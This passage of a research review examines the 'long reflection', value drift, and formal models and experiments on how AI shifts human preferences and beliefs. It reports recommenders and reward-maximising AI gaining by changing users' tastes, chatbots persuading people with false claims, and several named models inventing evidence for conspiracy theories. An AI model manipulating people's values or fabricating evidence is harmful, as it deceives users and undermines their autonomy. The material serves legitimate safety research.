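If a "safe" setting is one that leads people to their true values, Carlsmith's argument means that nobody can identify one unless the different procedures converge. Carlsmith thinks they might, at least in part, because hardly any plausible version of him would devote everything to eating bricks or torturing cats. A more modest standard would call a setting safe if it avoids results that almost every reasonable procedure would reject. By that standard, a designer can call centuries of addiction a failure without deciding which procedure is ideal. But the designer can't use it to show that Ana's final values are better than those of a copy who did the reading in reverse order.

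The brainwashing example also counts against the endorsement test. Approval given beforehand helps only if people can understand what they are approving. Christiano suggested idealising people in small steps, with each version approving the next. He thought this would work for obvious improvements, such as removing the threat of extinction, though even those involve value judgements, and harder questions would follow. Small steps don't fully protect people either, since the apps also changed Ana's values through a series of small requests.

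People in the open world also meet ideas in an arbitrary order, and those who set that order often want to sell something, so the flaws of a protected setting don't give the open world special authority. But the open world gives different people different experiences, which makes them less likely to all make the same mistake. A single setting that everyone entered would lose that advantage unless its designers deliberately reproduced that variety.

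### Competition as a check on bad thinking

Christiano's plan to have AI systems compete while their owners think would remove one of the pressures that distort values. Dai replied that it might also remove the pressure that keeps people reasonable. In Dai's view, beliefs work partly as signals, like clothes, and can drift as fashions do. Some groups happened upon useful standards of reasoning, and competition spread them. Dai says today's standards came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely because Europeans conquered other societies, or because those societies adopted the standards to avoid conquest or to match European living standards. If competition stopped, beliefs would continue to drift with nothing to correct them.

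Dai also asked what would motivate people to think at all. People argue partly to show that they are clever, loyal or rich, which helps them win allies, partners and jobs. It is hard to predict how they will argue once an AI secures all the resources they need. Gloor thinks people might think more carefully without rivals to impress, or they might adopt odder and more extreme values because nothing would tie those values to what motivates them in everyday life.

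Christiano agreed that competition is an important sanity check and that losing it is frightening. If people's resources don't depend on how well they think, they can spend enormous sums on projects that nobody really likes, and others can only wait for them to come to their senses. But he saw little evidence for widespread and permanent backsliding. He noted that many of the scenarios with a lot of backsliding depend on threats of violence or insecure property, while his plan assumes that people are safe and their property is secure.

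Dai admitted having no direct evidence of permanent backsliding, but described severe current cases. In local policy debates, people had begun to weigh arguments by the speaker's race or sex. Several people close to Dai had become certain that someone had stolen the US election from Donald Trump, and nothing Dai said could change their minds. These are anecdotes, and they come from the competitive open world. They suggest that people's standards can slip and that today's competition doesn't reliably prevent it.

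Dai and Christiano also guessed, without working from data, how much of the future's potential value humanity will lose because people deliberate badly. Dai put the loss at "easily" more than 50 per cent. Christiano guessed 10 per cent from easy failures, which the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10 per cent from hard ones. He thought competitive discipline might halve the easy losses but would do little about the hard ones. On his figures, competition might preserve about 5 per cent of the future's value, which has to be weighed against the values it distorts. Dai didn't estimate how much of the loss competition would prevent.

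Dai objected that figures as low as Christiano's imply that almost everyone eventually abandons their bad ideas, and asked what would make them do so. Christiano mainly worried that people would use AI to lock in a poor view before they had time to abandon it. For example, Ana, convinced at thirty-one that privacy is worthless, might order her AI never to let her reconsider. Christiano favoured paternalistic limits on some commitments of this kind, and such limits would be useful in the open world too.

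Christiano also suggested keeping some of the discipline of competition without the fighting. Countries could compete to be good places to live. People in a protected setting could look for decisions that would make them lose to outside rivals, then consider whether they still stood by those decisions. This exercise would require the judgement that Dai fears people will lose, and Christiano had no settled view.

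The open world may be losing the same check. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* summarises a 2024 talk by the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks competition between cultures has weakened greatly over the past few centuries because there are far fewer separate cultures, and famine and war eliminate fewer of them. If Hanson is right, a culture can drift in a harmful direction for a long time without suffering for it. A protected setting would then give up less than Dai's argument suggests, since competition outside it is already failing to correct such drift.

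### Removing traps without building new ones

In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, published in July 2026, Dai proposed a different aim for a long pause. Dai believes people are too flawed to make good use of more time to think, although the name "long reflection" suggests that they mainly lack time. Every moral theory they have has serious problems, and they are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy without realising how bad. Dai also sees much of morality as a competition for status that gives people little reason to think carefully. Dai is hopeful because humanity has somehow made progress on these problems over a very long period, and that progress may continue if people preserve the conditions for it and let nobody derail it.

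In the discussion below the essay, Ord replied that he saw the two projects as parts of the same thing. He is optimistic because people made so much moral progress over the last three thousand years, often when only a tiny and scattered minority were free to think about moral questions. If humanity removes the traps and allows enough time, ideally thousands of years, he expects it to succeed. He thinks people could improve on the present process, though formalising it might create new traps. Nobody organised the philosophy of that period, and he would leave future reflection mostly unorganised too, so he worries less that a bad initial design would doom it.

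The three-thousand-year record of moral progress comes from a world of trade, war and urgent problems, so it is better evidence for letting people carry on in that world than for moving them to a protected setting. The cause of the progress is also uncertain. One commenter found it easy to explain, arguing that rich people no longer need slaves because machines do the work, and that public figures behave well because millions of people are watching. The commenter thought the improvement was mostly superficial, since people condemn cruelty to animals but still pay for it. If technology caused much of the progress, a long pause in technology could slow the moral change that the pause was meant to encourage.

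Dai and Ord still disagreed about the order of events. Ord put security first, just as people put out a fire before settling down to think. Dai expected humanity to become secure only once the correction was largely complete, because until then people could go badly wrong or end the process early out of overconfidence. Ord conceded that removing every trap first is a simplification, but he expected traps inside the reflection to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. That assumption is crucial because a shift that everyone shares is hard to notice.

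Hanson thinks the long reflection would itself be a trap. *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (Hanson, 2021) opens by calling it "spectacularly bad", and *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, an online discussion, quotes the main argument. Many small choices by different people tend to push in the same direction, and within a few decades they add up to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Hanson thinks preventing all such changes for centuries would take much more intrusive control than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic, and that this control would deserve the name "world government".

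That government would also affect people's values. Hanson predicts that people would get used to a static world devoted to discussing values, and that many would come to see it as ideal. If ending the period required a strong consensus, a small group could block the decision, perhaps forever. A period of 10,000 years would span about four hundred generations, so almost everyone who took part would have grown up inside the arrangement and might pass the endorsement test for that reason alone. Small closed communities raise the same problem.

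In 2026, Ord called it a straw man to say that he and MacAskill had proposed banning every new technology until someone proved it safe or until the reflection ended. They would delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading humanity across the galaxy, and adopt each one when people judged the risk low enough or found it unavoidable. In the meantime people could use narrower tools, like software that helps mathematicians prove theorems.

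Ord's reply answers the objection that society would have to stand still, but it doesn't fully answer the objection about control. Some authority would still have to stop everyone on Earth from building superintelligence, possibly for thousands of years. A participant in the online discussion argued that people can delay a technology when it is expensive and offers them little personally, but not when they have strong selfish reasons to want it soon, as with a treatment that stopped ageing. Superintelligence may be just as tempting to whoever expects to own it. Ord's reply also doesn't explain who could end the reflection, or how they would overcome a veto.

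Part of the disagreement is about values, since people who mind value change less will give up less to prevent it. Some participants thought a possible future that Hanson has described, an economy run by emulated human brains, would be worse than a long reflection because it would contain so little of what people value now. Hanson replied that it contained a great deal he valued, and that he would prefer it to a reflection that never ended.

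### Who designs it and who gets in

The designers of a deliberation environment influence its results before anyone has deliberated. People commonly reply that the residents will become wiser than the designers and can correct the designers' mistakes. In an online debate about Christiano's 2012 procedure, a critic answered that the residents might never think of some problems, or might think of them only after altering their own minds. The critic proposed having many people look for flaws before the process starts and including a wide variety of people in it. But including more people would also create more ways for their interactions to go wrong.

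*Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues that people who write about the far future have paid too little attention to the classic arguments for markets and democracy. The long reflection is one of its two test cases. The paper recommends tools from law, economics, political science and public choice theory, which treats officials as people with interests of their own. Someone applying these tools to Ana's house would ask who appoints the designers, who pays them and who can dismiss them. The paper also finds that such tools tend to make bad futures look less likely. If so, an open world with working liberal institutions may be a stronger alternative than advocates of protection assume, although the paper warns against complacency.

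Choosing whom to admit is just as difficult. If experts choose other experts, the residents will share their blind spots. A lottery avoids this, but a small group chosen by lot may still contain nobody who would notice a particular mistake. A commenter on Dai's essay attributes moral progress to ideas spreading through a large network of people who have different blind spots and correct one another. The commenter doubts that even hundreds of like-minded people in a room could replace that network, but also worries that in the open world it could be dominated by a few AI systems, each producing huge amounts of similar text.

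Admitting everyone would preserve the variety, and no outsiders would have to live under conclusions they had no part in reaching. But a setting that includes everyone needs rules that cover the whole world, so Hanson's objection applies again. Several small settings with different designs would avoid both a single set of blind spots and a single government. Their participants would probably reach different conclusions and then have to settle their differences outside, where they would again face competition and persuasion.

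### Counterparts and remedies

Most of these distortions also occur in ordinary life, so a protected setting doesn't have to eliminate them to be an improvement. The proposed remedies are untested, and some conflict with each other. For instance, contact with ordinary life would restore a sense of urgency but make outside attack easier.

| Distortion in a protected setting | Counterpart in the open world | Proposed remedy |
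|---|---|---|
| Company or solitude influences conclusions | Friends, employers and feeds influence whom people hear | Vary the company and compare the results |
| Early ideas gain an advantage | Chance and recommender systems set the order | Try several orders, as in Gloor's experiments with copies |
| An AI adviser frames the questions | Chatbots and news outlets frame them, often for profit | Lang's co-reasoning |
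| Nothing feels urgent | Constant emergencies leave little time to think | Keep residents in contact with ordinary life |
| Residents break down or decide in haste | Rapid change disorients people | Small, slow changes and a waiting period |
| Simulations become addictive | Games and feeds become addictive | Supervision by other copies, as Carlsmith imagines |
| Arguments exploit quirks of the mind | Advertising and propaganda do the same | Quarantine and many independent checks |
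| Outsiders target the residents | Campaigns target voters and consumers | A loyal AI protector and no single final decision-maker |
| Standards of reasoning drift without competition | Competition between cultures weakens, as Hanson argues | Christiano's safe forms of competition |
| The arrangement becomes permanent | Small choices add up to irreversible change | Ord's delay of radical steps only, and limits on binding commitments |
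| Designers and members share blind spots | A few companies and AI systems dominate discussion | Outside criticism, varied membership and several rival settings |

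## Formal models of how values shift

Arguments about protected settings depend on quantities that people rarely state, such as how fast values change and how strongly software influences them. Formal models represent each quantity with a symbol so that people can derive the consequences. They don't measure the quantities, but they make it easier to see which assumptions a conclusion depends on. Most models describe the open world, where software learns from people while also changing them. One of Christiano's formulas applies to both protected settings and the open world, so it allows a rough comparison.

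### Recommenders that change tastes

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, modelled a person who uses a recommender system over a series of steps, numbered t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Their main symbols are:

- uₜ, the person's preferences at step t, written as a list with one number for each feature that content can have
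- sₜ, the slate, or set of items that the recommender shows at step t
- xₜ, the item the person picks from the slate, described by the same features as uₜ
- π, the policy, or rule by which the recommender chooses each slate from the record of earlier slates and choices
- zₜ, the person's internal state, which includes uₜ and anything else that affects later behaviour

An item's value to the person, which the model treats as engagement, is uₜ · xₜ. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. If Ana's preferences are 3 for science and 1 for gossip, an all-science article scores 3, and one that is half science, half gossip scores 2.

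In the simulations, people are more likely to pick items they value more. Their preferences also drift towards "convenient" ones, which they expect the recommender to satisfy, but they resist changes that would make them enjoy their current favourites less. This assumption about how preferences change comes from an economic theory, not from records of real users.

A recommender that maximises total engagement over a long period can increase that total by changing people's tastes, because some tastes are easier to serve than others. There may be more content for them, or the people who have them may click more predictably. Suppose that serving Ana's present tastes earns 2 points a day, while pushing her towards gossip earns 1 point a day for ten days and 4 points a day after that. After ten days the push has earned 10 points rather than 20, but after thirty days it has earned 90 rather than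 60. The engagement total doesn't show that her preferences have changed, so the designers may never notice that they rewarded the change.

To make such changes costly, Carroll and colleagues needed a standard for judging them. They did not try to define bad shifts. Instead they chose two paths that they considered fairly safe. On one, the person keeps the initial preferences, u₀. On the other, preferences change as they would if the recommender showed items at random, which serves as a rough substitute for having no recommender. Write these "natural" preferences as nₜ. The distance from a safe path is how much more the person values the chosen items than they would have if their preferences had followed that path. With the penalty, the recommender maximises the total over all steps of

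uₜ · xₜ + u₀ · xₜ + nₜ · xₜ.

An item therefore does best if it would please Ana as she is, as she was, and as she would have become without the recommender's guidance.

The unpenalised long-run recommender scored 7.49 for engagement, but −0.08 when judged by people's initial preferences and −1.09 by their natural ones. With the penalty, the three scores were 5.28, 6.21 and 4.57, which raised the total from 6.33 to 16.05. A recommender that looked only one step ahead also shifted preferences, though less, and its total was 9.69. The penalty still worked when the researchers trained the recommender on a user model that a neural network had learned from past recommendations and clicks, so a company might not need to know its users' true preferences.

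The penalty reduced engagement by about 30 per cent, a loss that a company that sells advertising may not accept. Some of the improvement in the total was also to be expected, because the penalised recommender was optimising that total. The researchers also designed the simulation so that manipulation would benefit the recommender. The experiment shows that an incentive to manipulate can exist and that a penalty can counter it, but field experiments are needed to find out how much real feeds change people.

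The penalty also flags good changes. If a recommender introduces Ana to moral philosophy and she comes to care about people she had ignored, she departs from both safe paths. uₜ is also limited to what someone would pick at the moment. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) distinguishes four layers of preference: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. A model of clicks mostly captures short-term wants, which can change while abstract values stay the same.

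### AI that can influence its own reward

Feeds are a special case of a broader problem. Designers often train an AI to maximise a reward that represents what a person wants, but the AI's actions may change what the person wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes this with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process models step-by-step choice with a set S of possible states of the world, a set A of actions, a rule T that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward R for each step.

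The dynamic version adds Θ, the set of mental states the person could be in. Each mental state θ covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects the person's judgement. T now gives the probabilities of the next world state sₜ₊₁ and mental state θₜ₊₁, given the current sₜ and θₜ and the AI's action aₜ. The reward R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) is the score someone in mental state θ would give that step. H is the number of steps the AI plans for. The same person can score the same step differently in different mental states, so the designers have to decide which scores count.

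In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially scores seeing one at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores seeing each further one at 100. If the AI's score for each step is Bob's judgment at the time, its total is zero after two steps and 100 after three. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his original ambition will persuade him to become a poet and keep him in that life.

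Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of what an aligned AI should maximise. "Inaction" in the table means always doing nothing, a policy they write as π_noop.

| Definition | What counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step, as the person judges it at the time | Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist pays |
| Final reward | Every step, as the person judges it at the end | Manipulation can pay even in a single step |
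| Initial reward | Every step, as the person would have judged it at the start | It can lock in bad values, or push Derek into poetry |
| Natural-shifts reward | Every step, judged by the preferences the person would have had under inaction | The AI can't help people improve on their natural course, and can still push Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, provided that preferences develop exactly as under inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |
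| Myopic reward | The next step only | Clickbait still pays, and the AI can't plan |
| Privileged reward | Every step, judged by one mental state, θ*, that the designers consider correct | The designers must choose θ*, and the AI may still push people away from it |
| ParetoUD | Only policies that every possible version of the person rates at least as highly as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

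UD in the last row stands for "unambiguous desirability". Among the policies that qualify, the AI must choose one that can't be improved for one version of the person without becoming worse for another. This resembles a very strict endorsement test applied to every version the person could become, as well as to the earlier and later selves. In Bob's case, the AI must stay silent because the ordinary Bob objects.

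The privileged reward is closest to the 2012 and 2018 proposals, in which an AI serves the values that people would reach after careful reflection. A deliberation environment could be a way to find θ*, but finding it would not be enough, as Derek's case shows. If θ* is a person's considered view that poetry matters most, the AI may still turn that person into someone who disagrees, because doing so produces the most poetry. People who leave the environment with good values would also need to tell their AI how it may treat them.

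Planning further ahead can strengthen an AI's incentive to influence people. Carroll and colleagues proved this for a simple case in which a person has two possible mental states and cannot return from the second to the first. If the second state gives a higher average reward per step than the first ever could, then under the real-time definition an AI that plans far enough ahead will always move the person into it. An AI that protected people during a long reflection would plan for centuries, so rewarding it for keeping them satisfied would be especially risky. A recommender that plans only a short way ahead also has a reason to influence people with clickbait, which brings in reward until users lose trust in the recommender.

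These examples don't prove that a ninth definition would fail too. But they assume that the AI knows every mental state a person could reach and how the person would judge its actions in each, so better knowledge of people's preferences wouldn't solve the problem.

The mathematics also cannot show that Bob's change is bad. Suppose the AI shows him how badly farms treat the animals he eats. He hates hearing about it the first time but is glad to know more from then on, so the scores could be exactly the same. Carroll and colleagues note that changing the story in this way, without changing the equations, can make the influence seem desirable.

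### Feedback between people and language models

When many people use the same AI, they can influence one another through it. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, modelled a group of N members, one language model and N − 1 people, who all estimate an unknown number μ. At each step, every member receives a new measurement of μ with random error. The people also tell the language model what they believe and how confident they are, and it combines their reports and sends back the result. λ₁ is the weight the language model gives each person's report, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives the language model's. A weight of 1 means accepting the stated confidence in full, and 0.1 means counting it at a tenth.

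The problem arises because people treat the language model's reply as independent evidence, although it contains their own earlier opinions. On each round trip, the model adds up N − 1 reports at weight λ₁, and each person then takes in the sum at weight λ₂, so old confidence is multiplied by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. The group finds the right answer if this multiplier is below 1, but if it is above 1, recycled opinion grows exponentially while new measurements add only a steady amount, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. With a hundred people and both weights at 0.2, the multiplier is 99 × 0.2 × 0.2, or about 4, so after five round trips the same evidence counts about a thousand times over. Larger groups are not automatically worse, because people tend to give each member of a large group less weight.

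Qiu and colleagues used copies of a small language model to simulate 100 people with differing opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum, including whether population decline would be good for future generations. Over 200 rounds, each simulated person consulted an "authority" whose only information was what the group believed. On every topic, opinions converged near one end of the scale. Some of this agreement may reflect the model's leanings, since the authority and the simulated people all ran on the same one. The simulated people also received no new evidence that might have corrected them.

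The researchers then looked for early signs of lock-in in 837,989 real conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They arranged the concepts in these conversations in a tree and measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts were, focusing on concepts about morality, politics or religion. Diversity fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5-turbo users.

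The trend also bent downwards after each of the three version updates that the researchers could study. Most other influences change smoothly, so a sudden bend suggests the update had an effect, though the researchers do not know why. When they followed the most active 1 per cent of users and allowed for other differences, all six measures of diversity fell after updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant, and the fall in the main measure narrowly missed significance.

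This is weak evidence of lock-in and weaker evidence of value change. People may discuss fewer topics with a chatbot because they have learned what it does well. Even a real loss of moral diversity could be progress, as when a society comes to agree that slavery is wrong. In the formal model, a shared belief can be false because μ has a true value, but on some views of ethics no such value exists.

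Training may reduce the double counting. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained two small language models to change their estimates when a report contained a new observation but not when it repeated an old one. After eight repetitions, their estimates had drifted about 90 per cent less than those of models with ordinary training. However, the models in the test were told where each report came from, and that information is often missing in everyday conversation.

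Software can also influence a group without persuading the people who use it. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) models people who hold an opinion x between 0 and 1 and post it online after an AI has rewritten or annotated it. Readers perceive the opinion as f(x), where f is the AI's effect. Suppose everyone starts at 0.5, each new opinion is 80 per cent what a person reads and 20 per cent their starting view, and the AI makes every post seem 0.05 higher. Opinions then settle at 0.7, a shift of 0.2, which is four times the AI's effect on any single post.

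### Assistants that hold people to their past values

A personal assistant could have the opposite effect and keep people as they were. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a user's values V, the assistant's picture of those values M, and the values E that would serve the user best in current conditions. At each step,

change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

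change in M = λ(V − M).

Here α is how strongly the assistant pulls the user towards its picture of them, w is how quickly the user learns from experience, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates its picture. If E moves at a steady speed v, the user eventually trails it by (v/w)(1 + α/λ). With the standard settings of w = 0.05 and α = λ = 0.1, the lag is 40v, compared with 20v for someone without an assistant. An assistant that updated five times as fast would cut the lag to 24v.

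In this model, people use an assistant more when its picture of their values matches those values, even if both are badly out of date. After conditions changed suddenly, a simulated population with highly influential assistants stayed poorly adapted and kept using them, while one with less influential assistants soon recovered. If institutions follow public opinion, they also adapt more slowly.

The model assumes that E is the right direction, so any lag counts as a loss. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this as a serious limitation because conditions could also reward giving up human rights. If Ana's country comes to punish people who care about privacy, an assistant that holds her to the values she had at thirty protects her, yet the lag is still calculated the same way. A deliberation environment would similarly keep out bad influences and delay good ones, but on a larger scale.

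None of these models has a variable for whether a lie or a good argument changed someone's values, so they can't separate value corruption from moral learning. Kanwal and Tran propose limiting how AI may influence people's preferences, so that changes remain coherent, well informed, acceptable on reflection and free of manipulation. These limits address that distinction, but applying them requires a clear test for manipulation, which Dai found lacking.

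### Multiplying what remains

Christiano's formula leaves the distinction to the people concerned. It is the sketch mentioned earlier for discouraging an AI from tampering with the deliberation it protects. For each short period, such as an hour, a person considers who they have become and says how much of their value disappeared in the change. If they lost 1 per cent, the share retained is r = 0.99. Much later, once the person is wise enough to understand everything the AI did, they give the outcome a final score F, from 0 for a barren universe to 1 for the best possible use of it. For n periods, the total score is

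F × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ.

Christiano multiplied the scores because adding them would let many pleasant hours make up for one catastrophic hour. If the AI kills someone and replaces them with an obedient robot, r falls to 0 for that hour and the total stays at 0 whatever the robot says later. Moral learning that the person welcomes doesn't lower r, but it can't push r above 1 either, so any benefit has to be counted in F.

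Christiano thought this way of combining the scores had many problems. A commenter worried that an AI could make changes that are each too small to notice but add up. A person losing 0.1 per cent of their value over a year would lose only about one part in nine million each hour, which nobody could report. The answers may also depend on the wording. Kanwal and Tran cite a classic experiment in which people preferred a medical treatment when they heard its survival rate instead of the equivalent death rate. Asking Ana what she has kept might produce a different score from asking what she has lost.

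The formula is still useful for comparing the two settings. The figures below are illustrative and not based on data. They set F to 1, measure time in years instead of hours, and assume that people retain 99.9 per cent of their value each year in the protected setting and 99 per cent in the open world. They also assume that a badly designed setting loses everything.

| Illustrative case | Calculation | Value retained |
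|---|---|---|
| Protected setting for 100 years | 0.999¹⁰⁰ | 90.5% |
| Open world for 10 years | 0.99¹⁰ | 90.4% |
| Protected setting for 100 years, with a 5% chance of bad design | 0.95 × 0.999¹⁰⁰ | 86.0% |
| Protected setting for 10 years, with the same chance | 0.95 × 0.999¹⁰ | 94.1% |
| Open world for 100 years | 0.99¹⁰⁰ | 36.6% |

The protected setting is ten times safer per year, but this gains almost nothing if deliberation there takes ten times as long. With a 5 per cent chance of bad design, it does better than ten years in the open world only if people finish within about 49 years. If deliberation takes the same time in both settings, the protected one is clearly safer. The comparison therefore depends on whether people in the open world would settle their values in ten years. If they never do, the losses continue, and after 69 years they exceed half of all value, the amount Dai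 guessed would be lost through bad deliberation.

A very long reflection would preserve values only if the yearly losses were extremely small. If people retained 99.9 per cent of their values each year, less than 0.01 per cent would remain after 10,000 years. To keep about 90 per cent for that long, they would have to retain 99.999 per cent each year.

These results assume that people never recover what they lose. Suppose instead that each year people in the open world lose 1 per cent of their remaining value but recover a tenth of what is still missing. The share retained then never falls below about 91 per cent, however long they take. Over a long period, a setting in which people can correct their mistakes, and still want to, may therefore do better than one with smaller losses and no recovery.

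### One shared design or several

The risk from a bad design also depends on how many designs people try. Suppose each design has a 10 per cent chance of failing completely. If everyone uses the same one, everyone's values have a 10 per cent chance of being lost. If people divide equally among five designs that fail independently, the chance that all five fail is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. The average share of people whose values survive is 90 per cent either way, because each person faces a 10 per cent risk. But the chance that at least one of the five fails is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent.

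Which arrangement is safer depends on what happens afterwards. If people from failed settings can learn from a successful one, a single success may be enough, and five designs are far better than one. If the five settle their differences by majority vote, the chance that three or more have failed is about 0.9 per cent, still much lower than the 10 per cent chance that a single design fails. But if one failed group could conquer the others or build a dangerous AI, a single failure might ruin everything, and the 41 per cent chance of at least one failure would make five designs worse than one.

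The figure of one in 100,000 also depends on the designs failing independently. If half of each design's 10 per cent risk comes from a flaw they all share, such as the same AI adviser, the chance that all five fail rises to about one in twenty. Contact between settings can also make them more alike. In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, strong enough social influence leads two groups whose circumstances call for opposite values to end up with the same average values, which suit neither group. The open world can lose its variety in the same way if most people take advice from the same few language models.

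## Experiments on persuasion by AI

The formal models include the strength of AI's influence as a parameter but don't estimate it. Randomised experiments have begun to estimate it, mostly for single conversations. In the usual design, people rate how far they agree with a statement, talk to a chatbot that tries to change their minds, and rate the statement again, while a control group chats about something harmless. AI is very persuasive once a conversation on the right subject is under way. How often such conversations happen in ordinary life is a separate question, but it matters for the comparison because an AI adviser in a deliberation environment would hold them all the time.

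### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares leading AI systems with people who persuade others as a sport or for a living. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, people rated one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100 before and after a typed conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

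The human persuaders included 132 ordinary online workers, the 87 best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, 19 professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them, and the top debaters could win up to £1,000. Compared with a control chat on a non-political subject, the ordinary workers moved opinions by 4.7 points, the canvassers by 6.9, the tournament's best performers by 7.2, the debaters by 8.3 and AI by about 13. Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI, read what it would have written at each point in their own conversations, and tried again. This time they moved opinions by 9.7 points, which was not reliably better than before.

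Speed seems to explain most of the AI's advantage. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, human and AI, those that made more claims persuaded more. The reason is unclear. Each claim may persuade a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that suits a particular person, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

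False claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones, and people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much the partner had made up. A false claim that works because nobody can check it in time is closer to manipulation than to persuasion, even in an open argument.

In the fourth experiment, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for that charity. Compared with the control chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI increased it by 21 pence.

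Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, 2,782 people rated the proposals again. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. When people in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave. The participants were paid volunteers typing to strangers. A friend, a doctor or someone in the same room might do better against an AI than the debaters did.

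### Raising and lowering false beliefs

Policy questions usually have decent arguments on both sides, so it is hard to say whether a change of opinion made anyone worse off. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, instead studied beliefs that are mostly false. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A chatbot, randomly assigned to one side, then argued for or against the theory. An automated fact-check classed 91 per cent of the theories as false.

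The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from which the researchers had removed nearly all the safeguards. This version lowered belief in the theory by 12.1 points when it argued against it and raised belief by 13.6 when it argued for it. The standard version lowered belief by 12.9 points and raised it by 11.9. On average, neither version was reliably more persuasive when it argued for the truth. In the first experiment, however, 16 per cent of people moved by 40 points or more when the chatbot argued against the theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued for it. People rated the misleading chatbot's arguments as stronger and its manner as more collaborative than the debunking chatbot's, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it.

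In the third experiment, the researchers told the standard version of the chatbot to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its power to raise belief fell by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, while its power to lower belief hardly changed. Part of the fall came from conversations in which the chatbot failed to promote the theory. This happened in about 15 per cent of the conversations where it was told to do so, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. When it did promote the theory, it kept 64 per cent of its earlier effect. It could still mislead with true statements by picking out suggestive facts and leaving out the context that made them harmless.

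The fourth experiment allowed four leading models of the time to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers can therefore build in this protection, though those of the other three models had not.

After the conversations, the researchers told people who had talked to a misleading chatbot that it had misled them, and a second AI conversation corrected the false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its level before the misleading conversation. This comes close to the endorsement test, because people learned how their belief had changed and then gave it up. But the correction came within minutes, from researchers who knew which conversations had been dishonest. Someone whose beliefs changed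 in the same way at home would first have to find out that the chatbot had misled them.

### Moral judgements and moral advice

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied moral judgments, which are closer to what people care about than conspiracy beliefs are, though with a much smaller sample. They recruited 53 people, mostly in their early twenties, at the University of Hong Kong. Each person rated eight short scenes from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), including one in which a manager promotes a relative despite her poor performance. A five-minute conversation followed each rating. In four of these, a chatbot discussed the scene and tried to shift the rating, arguing for leniency if it was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. The other four were about neutral subjects, such as whether the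 person preferred cats or dogs.

Among the 47 people who returned after two weeks, average ratings in the leniency conversations fell from 7.5 to 7.0 immediately afterwards and were 6.8 two weeks later. In the strictness conversations, which only 26 of them had, average ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Average ratings hardly changed after the neutral conversations.

The paper's title mentions lasting changes in values, but the results don't securely establish that the changes lasted or that they were changes in values. An unusually high or low answer tends to be followed by a more ordinary one even if nothing happens in between (regression to the mean). Because each person's first rating determined the direction of the argument, this drift would look like persuasion. To check for it, Teng and colleagues separated the control scenes that people had first rated above 5 from those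 they had rated below 5. Neither set drifted within the session, so the immediate effect appears real. Over the following two weeks, however, the high control ratings fell on their own while the persuaded ratings stayed where they were. The difference between them narrowed, so the further fall in the persuaded ratings is poor evidence that the effect grew.

It is also unclear whether anyone's values changed. To encourage leniency, the chatbot brought up motives, pressure and missing information. Someone who starts to suspect that the relative was the only candidate has changed their beliefs about what happened, but may still disapprove of favouritism just as much. Ratings of how much punishment the wrongdoer deserved shifted only slightly and inconsistently.

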